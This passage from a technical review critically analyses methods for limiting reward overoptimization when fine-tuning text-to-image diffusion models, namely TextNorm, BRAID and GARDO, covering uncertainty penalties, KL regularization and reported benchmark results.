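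TextNorm's upper limit of 1 might also reduce overoptimization, even if the softmax were a poor measure of confidence. In the second example, raising the true-prompt score from 1.2 to 2.2 lifts TextNorm only from 0.80 to 0.97, so the generator gains little from increasing an already high score.

Kim and colleagues describe the comparison as a measure of the reward model's confidence, which is only partly right. If the prompt asks for two dogs and the picture clearly shows three, the rival prompt for three dogs might score 1.6, against 1.2 for the true prompt and 0.2 for the other rival. TextNorm then returns 0.30. This score is low because the reward model correctly rates another prompt as a better fit, not because it is uncertain about the picture. Ctrl-U has a similar ambiguity, which can weaken a valid correction. The ambiguity does less harm in TextNorm, because a picture with the wrong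 number of dogs should get a low reward.

The method depends heavily on the choice of rival prompts. Simple rules are enough for counting prompts, where the rivals name the same object in other quantities. For more complicated prompts, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write the rivals, guided by examples of typical failures in eight categories. Some of these examples are questionable. One rival for "An umbrella on top of a spoon" is "An umbrella", which also describes a correct picture. The method also does not guard against mistakes that no rival describes, such as a dog with five legs.

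Long prompts would make this harder. The prompts in Ban and colleagues' benchmark, which they chose for their difficulty, average about 430 words and 30 requirements. Using one altered prompt for each requirement would require running the reward model 31 times per picture instead of once.

### Combining two reward models

PickScore did best overall on TIA2, but ImageReward was better on some prompts, so Kim and colleagues combined them. They apply TextNorm to each model separately and then either average the results or subtract a penalty for disagreement. With $k$ models, normalized scores $r_i^X$ and their mean $r_\mu^X$, the penalized version is

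$$r_\lambda^X = r_\mu^X - \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i^X - r_\mu^X\big)^2 .$$

The sum divided by $k$ is the variance, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two models give picture A scores of 0.60 and 0.60, and picture B scores of 0.95 and 0.30. B has the higher average, 0.625, but the penalty for its variance of 0.106 lowers its score to 0.519, below A's 0.60.

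The deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consist of networks trained on the same data, as do some ensembles of language reward models. ImageReward and PickScore have different architectures and were trained on different collections of preferences, so they should be less likely to make the same mistakes. With only two models, though, the variance is the square of half the gap between their scores, which can show that at least one model is wrong but not which one.

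### Which part helps

Kim and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured AUROC over all the prompts. PickScore alone reached 0.764. TextNorm with rival prompts written by a language model raised it to 0.780, and adding the second reward model raised it to 0.822. The second reward model therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.669 to 0.704 and then to 0.752, so the rival prompts accounted for a larger share of the gain there than in AUROC.

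With random prompts used for comparison, AUROC dropped to 0.641, well below that of PickScore alone. This is probably because the ranking formula subtracts a picture's score on those unrelated prompts. That score has little to do with whether the picture fits the true prompt, but it still varies from picture to picture, so subtracting it adds noise.

The ablation does not test the two reward models combined without rival prompts. If a rescaled average of ImageReward and PickScore also reached about 0.82, the rival prompts would be unnecessary on this benchmark. The average is unlikely to match the large improvement on five and six objects, where both models were very weak, but it is quite possible that it would do as well on the prompts that don't involve counting.

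The ablation also doesn't show that the variance penalty helps, because Kim and colleagues never compare it with the plain average on the same prompts. According to an appendix, they used the average for the two-object prompts and the penalty for the counting and comprehensive prompts, in order to demonstrate both. The figure of 0.822 therefore mixes the two methods, and more than half of the prompts behind it involved no penalty. Kim and colleagues released the images, the human labels and the rival prompts, so anyone could calculate both versions without generating new images.

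TextNorm's temperature and $\lambda$ were also tuned on TIA2 itself. Lightly tuning two numbers can't overfit 27,500 images by much, but it probably inflates TextNorm's benchmark scores a little. The tests on newly generated images avoid that problem.

### Putting the reward to use

Kim and colleagues used the reward with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in three ways. One was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the generator. With a larger $n$, the reward model is more likely to overrate at least one image. They tried $n$ = 16, 64 and 256, and in their examples the images selected using BLIP-2 got worse as $n$ grew.

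For supervised fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt and kept the 10 with the highest reward. They trained the generator on these for up to 1,000 steps, giving more weight to images with a higher reward. They tried five strengths of the KL penalty and kept the most successful one. For reinforcement learning, they used DDPO, a policy-gradient method, for up to 500 passes over the training prompts.

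Annotators then compared TextNorm's images with those from the original generator and from the other reward models. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for TextNorm.

| Method | Compared with | Fit to the prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | original | 32 / 52 / 16 | 16 / 73 / 11 |
| | ImageReward | 45 / 31 / 24 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| | PickScore | 32 / 52 / 16 | 19 / 68 / 13 |
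| Reinforcement learning | original | 51 / 34 / 15 | 21 / 46 / 33 |
| | ImageReward | 51 / 20 / 29 | 18 / 46 / 36 |
| | PickScore | 42 / 33 / 25 | 10 / 43 / 47 |
| Best of 256 | CLIP | 54 / 36 / 10 | 32 / 60 / 8 |
| | BLIP-2 | 69 / 27 / 4 | 54 / 44 / 2 |
| | ImageReward | 45 / 44 / 11 | 21 / 68 / 11 |
| | PickScore | 30 / 55 / 15 | 9 / 67 / 24 |

TextNorm wins on fit in every row, usually by about two to one. Under reinforcement learning, its lead over the original generator grows from 16 points to 36, but its lead over ImageReward grows only from 21 to 22, and over PickScore from 16 to 17. Kim and colleagues call the improvement under reinforcement learning "even more dramatic", which is true only of the comparison with the original generator.

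Image quality is a serious weakness of TextNorm. Annotators rated its images after reinforcement learning worse than the original generator's more often than better, and they preferred PickScore's images to TextNorm's by almost five to one. The gap with PickScore grows as optimization gets stronger, from 2 points with best-of-64 sampling to 15 with best-of-256 and 37 with reinforcement learning. Reducing overoptimization should keep the images good overall, and by that standard the reinforcement-learning result is mixed at best.

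Kim and colleagues suspect their own labels are responsible, because the annotators of the tuning data mainly judged how well images fit the prompt. That's plausible, but the softmax probably contributes too, since it cancels any reward an image gets for looking good regardless of the prompt.

They suggest optimizing fit and quality together. Ban and colleagues have since done something similar, training the generator FLUX.1-dev on both the checklist score and PickScore. They rescaled each reward within the group of images for a prompt before adding the two, so that neither would dominate. The checklist score rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%, whereas training on the checklist alone had raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. These percentages are weaker evidence than a human comparison because they use the same scores that the training optimized.

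### How far 30 prompts can carry the claim

The human evaluation of the fine-tuned generators was small. Kim and colleagues made eight images for each of 30 prompts and split each group of eight into two sets of four. Three people judged each of the 60 sets, for a total of 180 judgments per comparison.

Those judgments aren't independent. If TextNorm happens to work well for "four teddy bears", it will probably win most of the six judgments on that prompt. How much this matters depends on how strongly judgments on the same prompt agree, but the two extremes are easy to calculate. With a share of wins $w$, a share of losses $l$ and $n$ independent judgments, the standard error of the lead $w-l$ is

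$$\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}} .$$

For supervised fine-tuning against PickScore, $w$ is 0.32 and $l$ is 0.16, so the lead is 16 points. If all 180 judgments were independent, the standard error would be 5 points, and the lead would plausibly lie between 6 and 26. If judgments on the same prompt always agreed, the effective sample size would be 30, the number of prompts. The standard error would then be 12 points and the range would be −9 to 41, which includes zero. The actual standard error is somewhere between 5 and 12 points.

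By the stricter calculation, only two of the twelve fine-tuning results in the table are clearly different from zero. Both are from reinforcement learning, where TextNorm leads the original generator on fit and trails PickScore on quality. TextNorm also leads ImageReward and PickScore on fit in every comparison, and the larger benchmark supports those leads, so it probably does improve fit. The abstract's "twice as many wins" is much less certain as an estimate of the size of that improvement.

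With about 70 prompts, a 16-point lead would be at least two standard errors above zero even in the worst case. Accounting for luck in training would take several training runs with each reward, no matter how many prompts were used.

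## BRAID: subtracting uncertainty from the reward

TextNorm can subtract a penalty when two ready-made preference models disagree. BRAID applies the same idea to a reward model that developers have to train on a limited set of scored images. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) designed BRAID mainly for problems such as DNA design, where feedback is expensive to collect, but they also tested it on images (*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*).

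### A fixed set of scores

BRAID is a method for fine-tuning a pretrained generator using a fixed collection of scored images, when no more scores can be obtained. The obvious approach is to train a reward model $\hat r$ on the collection and then fine-tune the generator to raise $\hat r$.

This can go wrong in two ways. The generator may drift toward outputs that aren't natural images. It may also produce natural images of a kind that is rare in the collection, for which $\hat r$ is unreliable. Some of these images get scores that are too high and others get scores that are too low, and fine-tuning favors the ones scored too high.

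BRAID has a separate penalty for each problem. It looks for the generator $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\hat r(x) - \hat g(x)\big] - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}),$$

where $\hat g(x)$ estimates the uncertainty of the reward at image $x$, $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained generator, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The KL penalty keeps the generator close to natural images, since it becomes infinite if $p$ makes something that $p_{\text{pre}}$ never would. It doesn't depend on which images have scores, so it can't single out natural images that the reward model knows little about. The uncertainty term covers those, but it ignores what the pretrained generator has learned about natural images.

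The uncertainty term changes how often the fully optimized generator makes one image compared with another that was equally common before fine-tuning:

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{[\hat r(x_1)-\hat g(x_1)]-[\hat r(x_2)-\hat g(x_2)]}{\alpha}\right).$$

With the KL penalty alone and $\alpha = 0.1$, overrating an image by 0.3 gives a ratio of about 20. If $\hat g$ is also 0.3 higher for the overrated image, the ratio returns to 1. If it is only 0.2 higher, the ratio is 2.7.

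### Two ways to estimate the uncertainty

One version of BRAID uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an image's score from the scores of similar images. A function $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two images are. Write $\mathbf{k}(x)$ for the list of similarities between a new image and every scored one, and $\mathbf{K}$ for the table of similarities among the scored images. The uncertainty is then

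$$\hat g(x) = c\,\sqrt{k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)} ,$$

where $\lambda$ allows for noise in the scores and $c$ sets the size of the penalty.

With a single scored image, $k(x,x)=1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the square root is 1 for a new image whose similarity to the scored one is 0. It falls to 0.88 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 0.30 for an identical image. Ten scored copies of that image would lower it to 0.10. The scores don't appear under the square root, so $\hat g$ measures how unfamiliar an image is. It is small in a region full of scored examples even if the reward model fits their scores badly.

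For a neural network, Uehara and colleagues describe the image by the values in its last layer and compute similarities from those values.

The other version uses the bootstrap. It draws several datasets at random from the original, each the same size as the original. It can draw an image more than once, so each dataset contains only about 63% of the original images. It trains one reward model on each dataset and uses the lowest score as the reward. If four models score an image 6.9, 7.1, 7.4 and 8.6, the reward is 6.9, which is 0.6 below their mean. The reduction is small for images similar to the training data, because the models tend to agree on them.

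With four models whose scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest score is on average about one standard deviation below the mean. Taking the minimum is therefore roughly the same as subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, but it doesn't require choosing the size of the penalty. The penalty grows slowly as models are added.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Uehara and colleagues prove that BRAID's generator can't be much worse than certain other generators. Their main assumption is that, with high probability, $\hat g$ is at least as large as the reward model's error on every image that the pretrained generator can make:

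$$|\hat r(x) - r(x)| \le \hat g(x),$$

where $r$ is the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, the penalized reward $\hat r - \hat g$ never exceeds the true reward and never falls more than $2\hat g$ below it.

Now take any other generator $\pi$. BRAID's generator $\hat p$ does at least as well as $\pi$ on the penalized objective. On the true objective, it can therefore trail $\pi$ by at most the average of $2\hat g$ over the images that $\pi$ makes. If $\pi$ makes only kinds of images found in the scored collection, this gives

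$$J_\alpha(\pi) - J_\alpha(\hat p) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{C_\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{off}}}[\hat g(x)^2]} .$$

Here $J_\alpha$ is the average true reward minus the KL penalty, and $p_{\text{off}}$ is the distribution of the scored images. $C_\pi$ measures how poorly the scored images cover the images that $\pi$ generates. If $\pi$ generates some kind of image nine times as often as it occurs among the scored images, and no kind exceeds that factor, $C_\pi$ is 9.

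If $\hat g$ is typically 0.05 on the scored images, BRAID's generator can trail this $\pi$ by at most $2 \times 3 \times 0.05 = 0.3$. With $C_\pi = 100$, the limit is 1.0, the full range of the reward, so the guarantee is nearly useless. The bound therefore guarantees that BRAID can compete with generators whose images resemble the scored ones, but not that it will find the best possible images. A refined version of the bound can cover some images outside the collection if the reward model extrapolates well.

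The assumption is demanding because, for a Gaussian process, the proof requires that the model can represent the true reward exactly. The lowest of four bootstrap scores can also be too high. If each model has an even chance of overrating an image and their errors are independent, all four overrate one image in 16, and fine-tuning tends to find such images. Shared errors would make these images more common.

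In the image experiment, Uehara and colleagues deliberately gave the reward model fewer layers and units than the network that defines the true aesthetic score, so it may be unable to match that score exactly. The theorem gives a reason to subtract uncertainty from the reward, but its guarantee doesn't extend to the generators they tested.

### Making prettier animals

Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make attractive pictures from prompts such as "cat" and "dog". They used 255,490 images from AVA, an aesthetics dataset, but replaced its human ratings with scores from the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, a public network, because they also used it to evaluate the results. Their reward model was a small network trained to predict these scores from an image's CLIP embedding.

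For evaluation, they also used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to check whether the requested animal was in the picture. If LLaVA found it, the true score was the LAION predictor's score, and otherwise it was 0. LLaVA made no errors when they compared it with human evaluators on Stable Diffusion's animal pictures.

The main baseline fine-tuned the generator with the same KL weight, 1, but without the uncertainty term. These are its results at four points in training, each based on 400 images. The last column, calculated from the other two, leaves out the images that failed the animal check.

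| Generator | Mean true score | Images without the requested animal | Mean score of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.79 | 0 | 5.79 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 6.23 | 0 | 6.23 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 6.48 | 50 | 7.41 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 0.20 | 389 | 7.27 |

Ordinary reward training worked well up to the second checkpoint. By the fourth, 97% of the pictures no longer showed the requested animal, so the KL penalty at this strength didn't prevent reward hacking.

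Both versions of BRAID scored higher than this baseline and higher than offline guidance, which steers the generator toward high scores while it makes an image. The paper shows the overall comparison only as a chart, but it also prints one scored example per method for each of eight animals. These scores average 6.00 for guidance, 6.78 for training without the uncertainty term, 7.51 for the Gaussian-process version and 7.58 for the bootstrap version. The examples show a gain in the same direction as the chart, but eight selected pictures per method are weak evidence for its size.

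Uehara and colleagues compared each method at the checkpoint with the best true score, so BRAID didn't win merely because the baseline collapsed. But choosing checkpoints this way requires scoring new images, which the fixed-data setting is supposed to rule out. A developer without those scores would have to guess when to stop training, and the uncertainty term might then matter even more.

It is less clear that the term worked by catching errors in the learned reward. The paper shows four nearly identical pictures made for different animals, and the LAION predictor, which also supplied the training scores, gives them all between 9.10 and 9.28. A reward model that rated such pictures highly would therefore have reproduced the predictor's scores accurately. The problem is that neither network's score depends on the prompt. BRAID probably helped because the pictures were unlike anything in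 AVA, and it discourages unfamiliar images whether or not their scores are accurate.

A stronger KL penalty might also have prevented the collapse, but the experiment doesn't include that run. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) provides some evidence from language models. It fine-tuned a small language model using five reward models, with a much larger reward model standing in for true quality. Using the lowest of the five scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a KL weight of 0.2, and performance suffered significantly. This supports using the two penalties together, at least for text.

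The Gaussian-process result is also hard to interpret because Uehara and colleagues set the penalty's strength, $c$, to 0.001. If $k(x,x)$ is at most 1, as their theory assumes, $\hat g$ can't exceed 0.001, which is negligible when most scores lie between 5 and 8. Large values in the network's last layer may make $\hat g$ much bigger, but the paper doesn't report the size of $\hat g$. The Gaussian-process version beat the baselines at every strength from 0.0005 to 0.05, which Uehara and colleagues attribute to robustness. The bootstrap result is easier to trust as evidence for pessimism because it doesn't depend on $c$.

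### Subtracting and multiplying

BRAID subtracts uncertainty from a reward, while Ctrl-U multiplies a loss by a weight that shrinks as disagreement grows. The two operations can rank images differently. Suppose the scores from several reward models have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for image A, and a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for image B.

| Rule | Image A | Image B | Higher |
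|---|---|---|---|
| Mean alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean minus variance | 0.65 | 0.69 | B |
| Mean times exp(−variance) | 0.70 | 0.69 | A |
| Mean times exp(−standard deviation) | 0.55 | 0.63 | B |

Subtracting one standard deviation puts B clearly ahead. Multiplying by exp(−variance) leaves A slightly ahead, even though A's score is far less certain. This is partly because the variance is smaller than the standard deviation when both are below 1. But the order also changes between subtracting the variance and multiplying by exp(−variance). For a small variance $v$, multiplying a reward $r$ by $e^{-v}$ lowers it by about $rv$, while subtraction lowers it by $v$, so multiplication lowers any reward between 0 and 1 by less.

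Multiplication also depends on where the scale's zero is. If we add 6 to both means, subtracting the standard deviation gives 6.4 and 6.6, and B leads by the same 0.2 as before. Multiplying by exp(−variance) now gives 5.37 and 6.63, so B leads by 1.26, although nothing about the images has changed. This is awkward for preference models trained on comparisons, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

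When rewards are negative, multiplication can favor uncertain images. Suppose image C has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, and image D has a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Multiplying each mean by exp(−variance) gives −0.29 for C and −0.40 for D, so C ranks higher even though it is worse and less certain. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives −1.8 for C and −0.5 for D, which keeps D ahead.

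Ctrl-U's weighting applies to a loss, which is a negative reward, so it needs either the added penalty on disagreement or a detached weight. A detached weight only reduces how much the generator learns from an uncertain score, whereas subtracting uncertainty from the reward pushes the generator away from uncertain images. Subtraction is the better fit when the generator is likely to learn to produce images that the reward model overrates, and weighting is better when the uncertain feedback is probably noise.

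### Good images that look unfamiliar

Subtracting uncertainty penalizes an unfamiliar image even when its high score is correct. Suppose the generator makes a picture in a new style, and the reward model correctly gives it 0.95. Because the collection contains nothing like it, its uncertainty $\hat g$ is 0.4 and its penalized reward is 0.55. An ordinary picture with a reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.1 has a penalized reward of 0.60. If the pretrained generator makes both equally often and $\alpha$ is 0.1, full optimization without the uncertainty term would make the new style about 12 times as common as the ordinary picture. With the term, the ordinary picture would be about 1.6 times as common as the new style.

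More training can't correct this, because the scored collection never grows. He and colleagues similarly object that a constant KL penalty keeps the generator near its reference model and stops it from finding new solutions.

If developers can get more scores, high uncertainty becomes a reason to try an image. *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces SEIKO, which adds $\hat g$ to the reward instead of subtracting it, or uses the highest bootstrap score instead of the lowest. The new style would then get 1.35 and the ordinary picture 0.80. SEIKO generates images with high adjusted rewards, gets true scores for them and retrains the reward model. The generator keeps the new style if it is good; otherwise, the mistake uses up a few scores, and the reward model learns from them.

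In a protein design test, SEIKO's two versions reached 3.84 and 3.87, compared with 3.62 for a version without the added uncertainty. That version also lacked the KL penalty that limits the change in each round, so the gain can't be attributed to optimism alone. In their tutorial, Uehara and colleagues recommend pessimism for fixed data and optimism when new scores are available.

Another form of pessimism may penalize new styles less. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the lowest reward among slightly altered versions of an image, all scored by the same reward model. An image loses a lot of reward only if small changes would sharply lower its score. The paper reports that people tend to prefer images with such fragile scores less, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. An unfamiliar image with a stable score would keep most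 of its reward. But if the reward model overrates an image and all its altered versions by the same amount, this method won't correct the error.

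## GARDO: using disagreement to decide which samples to restrain

BRAID lowers the reward of an uncertain image. GARDO, which He and colleagues released in December 2025, leaves the reward unchanged and uses uncertainty to choose which images get a KL penalty, only about one in ten. GARDO also updates the reference model during training and adds a bonus for varied images. The published experiments don't separate the effect of choosing images from the effect of updating the reference model, so it is hard to tell how much the uncertainty estimate helps.

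### What it costs to restrain every image

GARDO builds on an algorithm from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, which brought GRPO to flow-matching models. These are close relatives of diffusion models in which the noisy image is a straight mix of a clean image $x_0$ and noise $x_1$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 ,$$

with $t$ between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. Generation normally has no randomness after the first noise draw, which leaves reinforcement learning little to explore, so Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step. The KL penalty is again proportional to a squared distance, this time between the velocities that the fine-tuned and reference networks predict.

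Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, color and position of objects. GenEval accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without a KL penalty. DeQA, a separate image-quality score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. Applying the penalty to every image therefore largely preserved quality, but training took longer, and some prompts still showed reward hacking.

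He et al. object that the penalty slows training. In their runs with the same generator and reward, GRPO reached 0.95 after 2,000 steps without a penalty, but 0.81 with a penalty of strength $\beta = 0.01$ on every image. To test whether a fixed reference also blocks new abilities, they trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. Accuracy on ten objects was 28% without a penalty, 27% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 9% with $\beta = 0.04$. The stronger penalty clearly limited the generator on this task, while the weaker one had little effect there but lowered accuracy on the trained counts from 77% to 56%.

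### Do accurate rewards need restraint?

The case for restraining only some images starts from the known optimum of the KL-penalized objective, this time for images that the reference model may not make equally often. If $\Delta$ is the proxy reward of image $x_1$ minus that of image $x_2$, then

$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)} .$$

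Fine-tuning shifts the ratio toward the image the proxy ranks higher, which is the worse one only if the proxy ranks them wrongly. He et al. conclude that only images with a misleading reward need a penalty.

This doesn't follow, because without the penalty, a tiny difference in reward can make the generator favor one picture almost exclusively, even when every score is correct. If two good pictures have rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 and $\beta = 0.04$, the optimal generator makes the second 1.28 times as often as the first. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and the optimal generator makes only the second. Training stops well short of that, but Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on PickScore without a penalty. Image quality stayed high, but the pictures converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical results.

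The penalty also preserves qualities that the reward doesn't measure. Suppose two images show a shop front with the right word on the sign, but one is a clean photograph and the other is full of noise. A text reader gives both a reward of 1, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model. If the reference model generates the clean image nine times as often as the noisy one, the fine-tuned generator does too. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective maintains that ratio.

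He and colleagues treat the same reference term as a fault. They are also right that it keeps good images rare when the reference model rarely makes them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which doesn't study images, takes a sensible middle position. It argues that a KL penalty ties the model to the base model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one of its experiments, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. For an image generator trained with a text reader as its reward, the base model's mix is probably worth keeping, since most of its pictures look reasonable.

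So a uniform penalty can be wasteful, but an accurate reward isn't enough reason to remove the penalty. This objection applies less to GARDO than to the argument for it, because GARDO's uncertainty signal would probably flag the noisy shop front.

### A signed comparison between unlike reward models

GARDO compares the reward that it optimizes with two auxiliary models: ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic scorer, the network that also supplied the scores in BRAID's image experiment. Their scores have different scales, so it first converts each score to a win rate $w$, the share of images in the batch that the image beats. The uncertainty of image $x$ is

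$$U(x) = w(\tilde R(x)) - \frac{1}{2}\big[w(\hat R_1(x)) + w(\hat R_2(x))\big],$$

where $\tilde R$ is the optimized reward and $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the auxiliary ones. The table compares this signal with the ordinary variance of the three win rates.

| Optimized reward | Aesthetic scorer | ImageReward | $U$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.062 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
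| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.60 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.107 |

In the first row, the image beats 90% of the batch on the optimized reward but only 40% on average under the auxiliary models, a difference of 0.5. In the second, all three roughly agree, and the difference is only $0.9 - 0.85 = 0.05$.

The third image has a higher variance than the first, but its $U$ is negative. $U$ flags only suspiciously high rewards, whereas variance treats high and low ones alike. This is useful because a generator exploits rewards that are too high. But $U$ doesn't flag a good image whose reward is too low, so training will still push the generator away from that image. The last row has the largest variance, but the two auxiliary models disagree in opposite directions, so their disagreements cancel out in the average.

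"Uncertainty" is a loose name for $U$. A text-recognition model can read the letters on a sign correctly even when the image is ugly. A high $U$ then means that the image scores better on the optimized reward than on attractiveness and general preference. For rule-based rewards, this gap may be more useful than a measure of real uncertainty, because their main weakness is the qualities they don't measure.

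The signal assumes that the auxiliary models are right where the optimized reward is wrong. If all three overrate an image, $U$ stays near zero and the image is not penalized. This is a real risk, since *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators exploited a wide range of rewards by making pictures full of artifacts.

Disagreement can also come from errors in the auxiliary models. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, ImageReward performed close to chance on prompts for four or more objects, and the aesthetic scorer does not use the prompt at all. A plain picture with exactly ten giraffes could therefore get a high $U$ because it is plain, even though the object detector counted correctly.

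### The gate

For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images. GARDO ranks them by $U$ and adds a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.04$ to the top 10%, which is two or three images. Averaged over all the images, the penalty's coefficient is 0.004, less than half of the 0.01 in the uniform baseline.

A flagged image keeps its full advantage. If its reward was high, the update still makes it more likely, and the penalty only discourages changes to the predicted velocity along the steps that produced it. Unlike GARDO's gate, BRAID's subtraction can turn a high reward into a low one.

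Because the gate uses a percentile, it flags some images even when every model agrees. During training, the share of images it flags is multiplied by 1.1 when the batch's average $U$ exceeds every average in a 20-epoch window, and by 0.9 when the average falls below all of them.

But as published, that average measures very little of the disagreement between reward models. When three images have no ties, every reward model gives them win rates of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in some order. These always average 1/3, so the average $U$ is exactly zero even if the models rank the images in opposite orders. Only ties, which count as a win for neither image, can change it. They are common with rule-based rewards, where many images can get full marks. As the generator improves and more images get full marks, the average $U$ falls and the rule penalizes fewer images. The adjustment therefore responds to ties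 rather than to how trustworthy the reward is. He and colleagues report that the penalized share stayed around 10%, so this probably did little harm in their runs.

### A reference model that moves

GARDO copies the current generator into the reference model whenever the KL loss passes 0.0001, or after 100 steps if it hasn't, so the reference changes at least about 20 times in 2,000 steps. GARDO's algorithm replaces the reference outright, although the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls this a moving average.

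Right after a reset, the generator and the reference are identical, so both the penalty and its gradient are zero. The penalty then grows as the generator moves away, and a large enough value triggers the next reset. The penalty limits how fast the generator changes, but not how far it can move from the original model. If the reward model makes the same mistake throughout training, the generator can still exploit that mistake through many small changes.

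Resets have a better record when the reward is reliable. In language-model training, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reset both the reference and the optimizer when scores dropped or stopped improving, which let training continue. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that repeated resets can bring a model to the optimum while keeping the base model's coverage of good answers, if each round of training is accurate enough. The reward in use defines that optimum, so the result doesn't guarantee quality when the reward is wrong.

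*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this more directly, again on language models. Adding resets to a KL penalty sometimes worked better than the penalty alone. With the most accurate reward model, the combination did slightly better than the paper's own method, but with a weaker reward model it did significantly worse. GARDO uses resets where the reward is expected to be misleading, so it depends heavily on the gate to catch the errors.

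### The diversity bonus

To keep the images varied, GARDO runs each one through DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, and measures its cosine distance $d_i$ from the most similar other image for the same prompt. If the image's advantage is positive, GARDO multiplies it by $d_i$. For two images with an advantage of 1 and distances of 0.05 and 0.20, the advantages become 0.05 and 0.20, so the more unusual image counts four times as much. Negative advantages don't change, so the generator isn't rewarded for making strange, bad images.

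He and colleagues say this amplifies the reward of varied images, but multiplying by a distance below 1 shrinks it. If the reported score of 21.84 is a percentage, images that the original model makes for the same prompt are about 0.22 apart on average, and the nearest one is usually closer. Unless the code rescales the distances, the bonus cuts updates toward good images to roughly a fifth of their size or less, while leaving updates away from bad images at full strength. That alone would restrain training considerably, and it might account for some of the improvement in image quality and variety.

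### What GARDO achieved

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval or a text reader as the reward. To look for reward hacking, He and colleagues scored pictures for 200 other prompts, four per prompt, with models that the generator wasn't trained to please. The GenEval runs all lasted 2,000 steps:

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
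|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No KL penalty, advantages not divided by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image, $\beta = 0.01$, no division | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
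| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The paper counts all the scores to the right of GenEval as unseen, but the aesthetic scorer and ImageReward help decide which images get the penalty, so PickScore and HPSv3 are better checks. GARDO prevents most of the decline in both scores, though they stay slightly below the original model's. The uniform penalty keeps both scores higher than GARDO does but leaves GenEval at 0.81.

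After 600 steps with the text reader as the reward, the model trained with GARDO spelled 92% of the text correctly and scored 9.75 on HPSv3. The model trained without a penalty reached 93% but scored 8.11, and the one trained with the uniform penalty reached 86% and scored 9.89. Continuing GARDO to 1,400 steps raised text accuracy to 96% but lowered HPSv3 to 9.51, a slight drop in quality.

GARDO learns faster than GRPO with a uniform penalty when compared at equal steps, but these comparisons don't show that it ends up with a better generator. Liu and colleagues also reached 0.95 on GenEval in their longer run with a penalty on every image, and their PickScore rose from 22.34 to 22.37, while GARDO's fell from 22.40 to 22.34. The two groups report different aesthetic scores for the original model, so it is safer to compare changes than levels, and the uniform penalty did at least as well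 by that measure.

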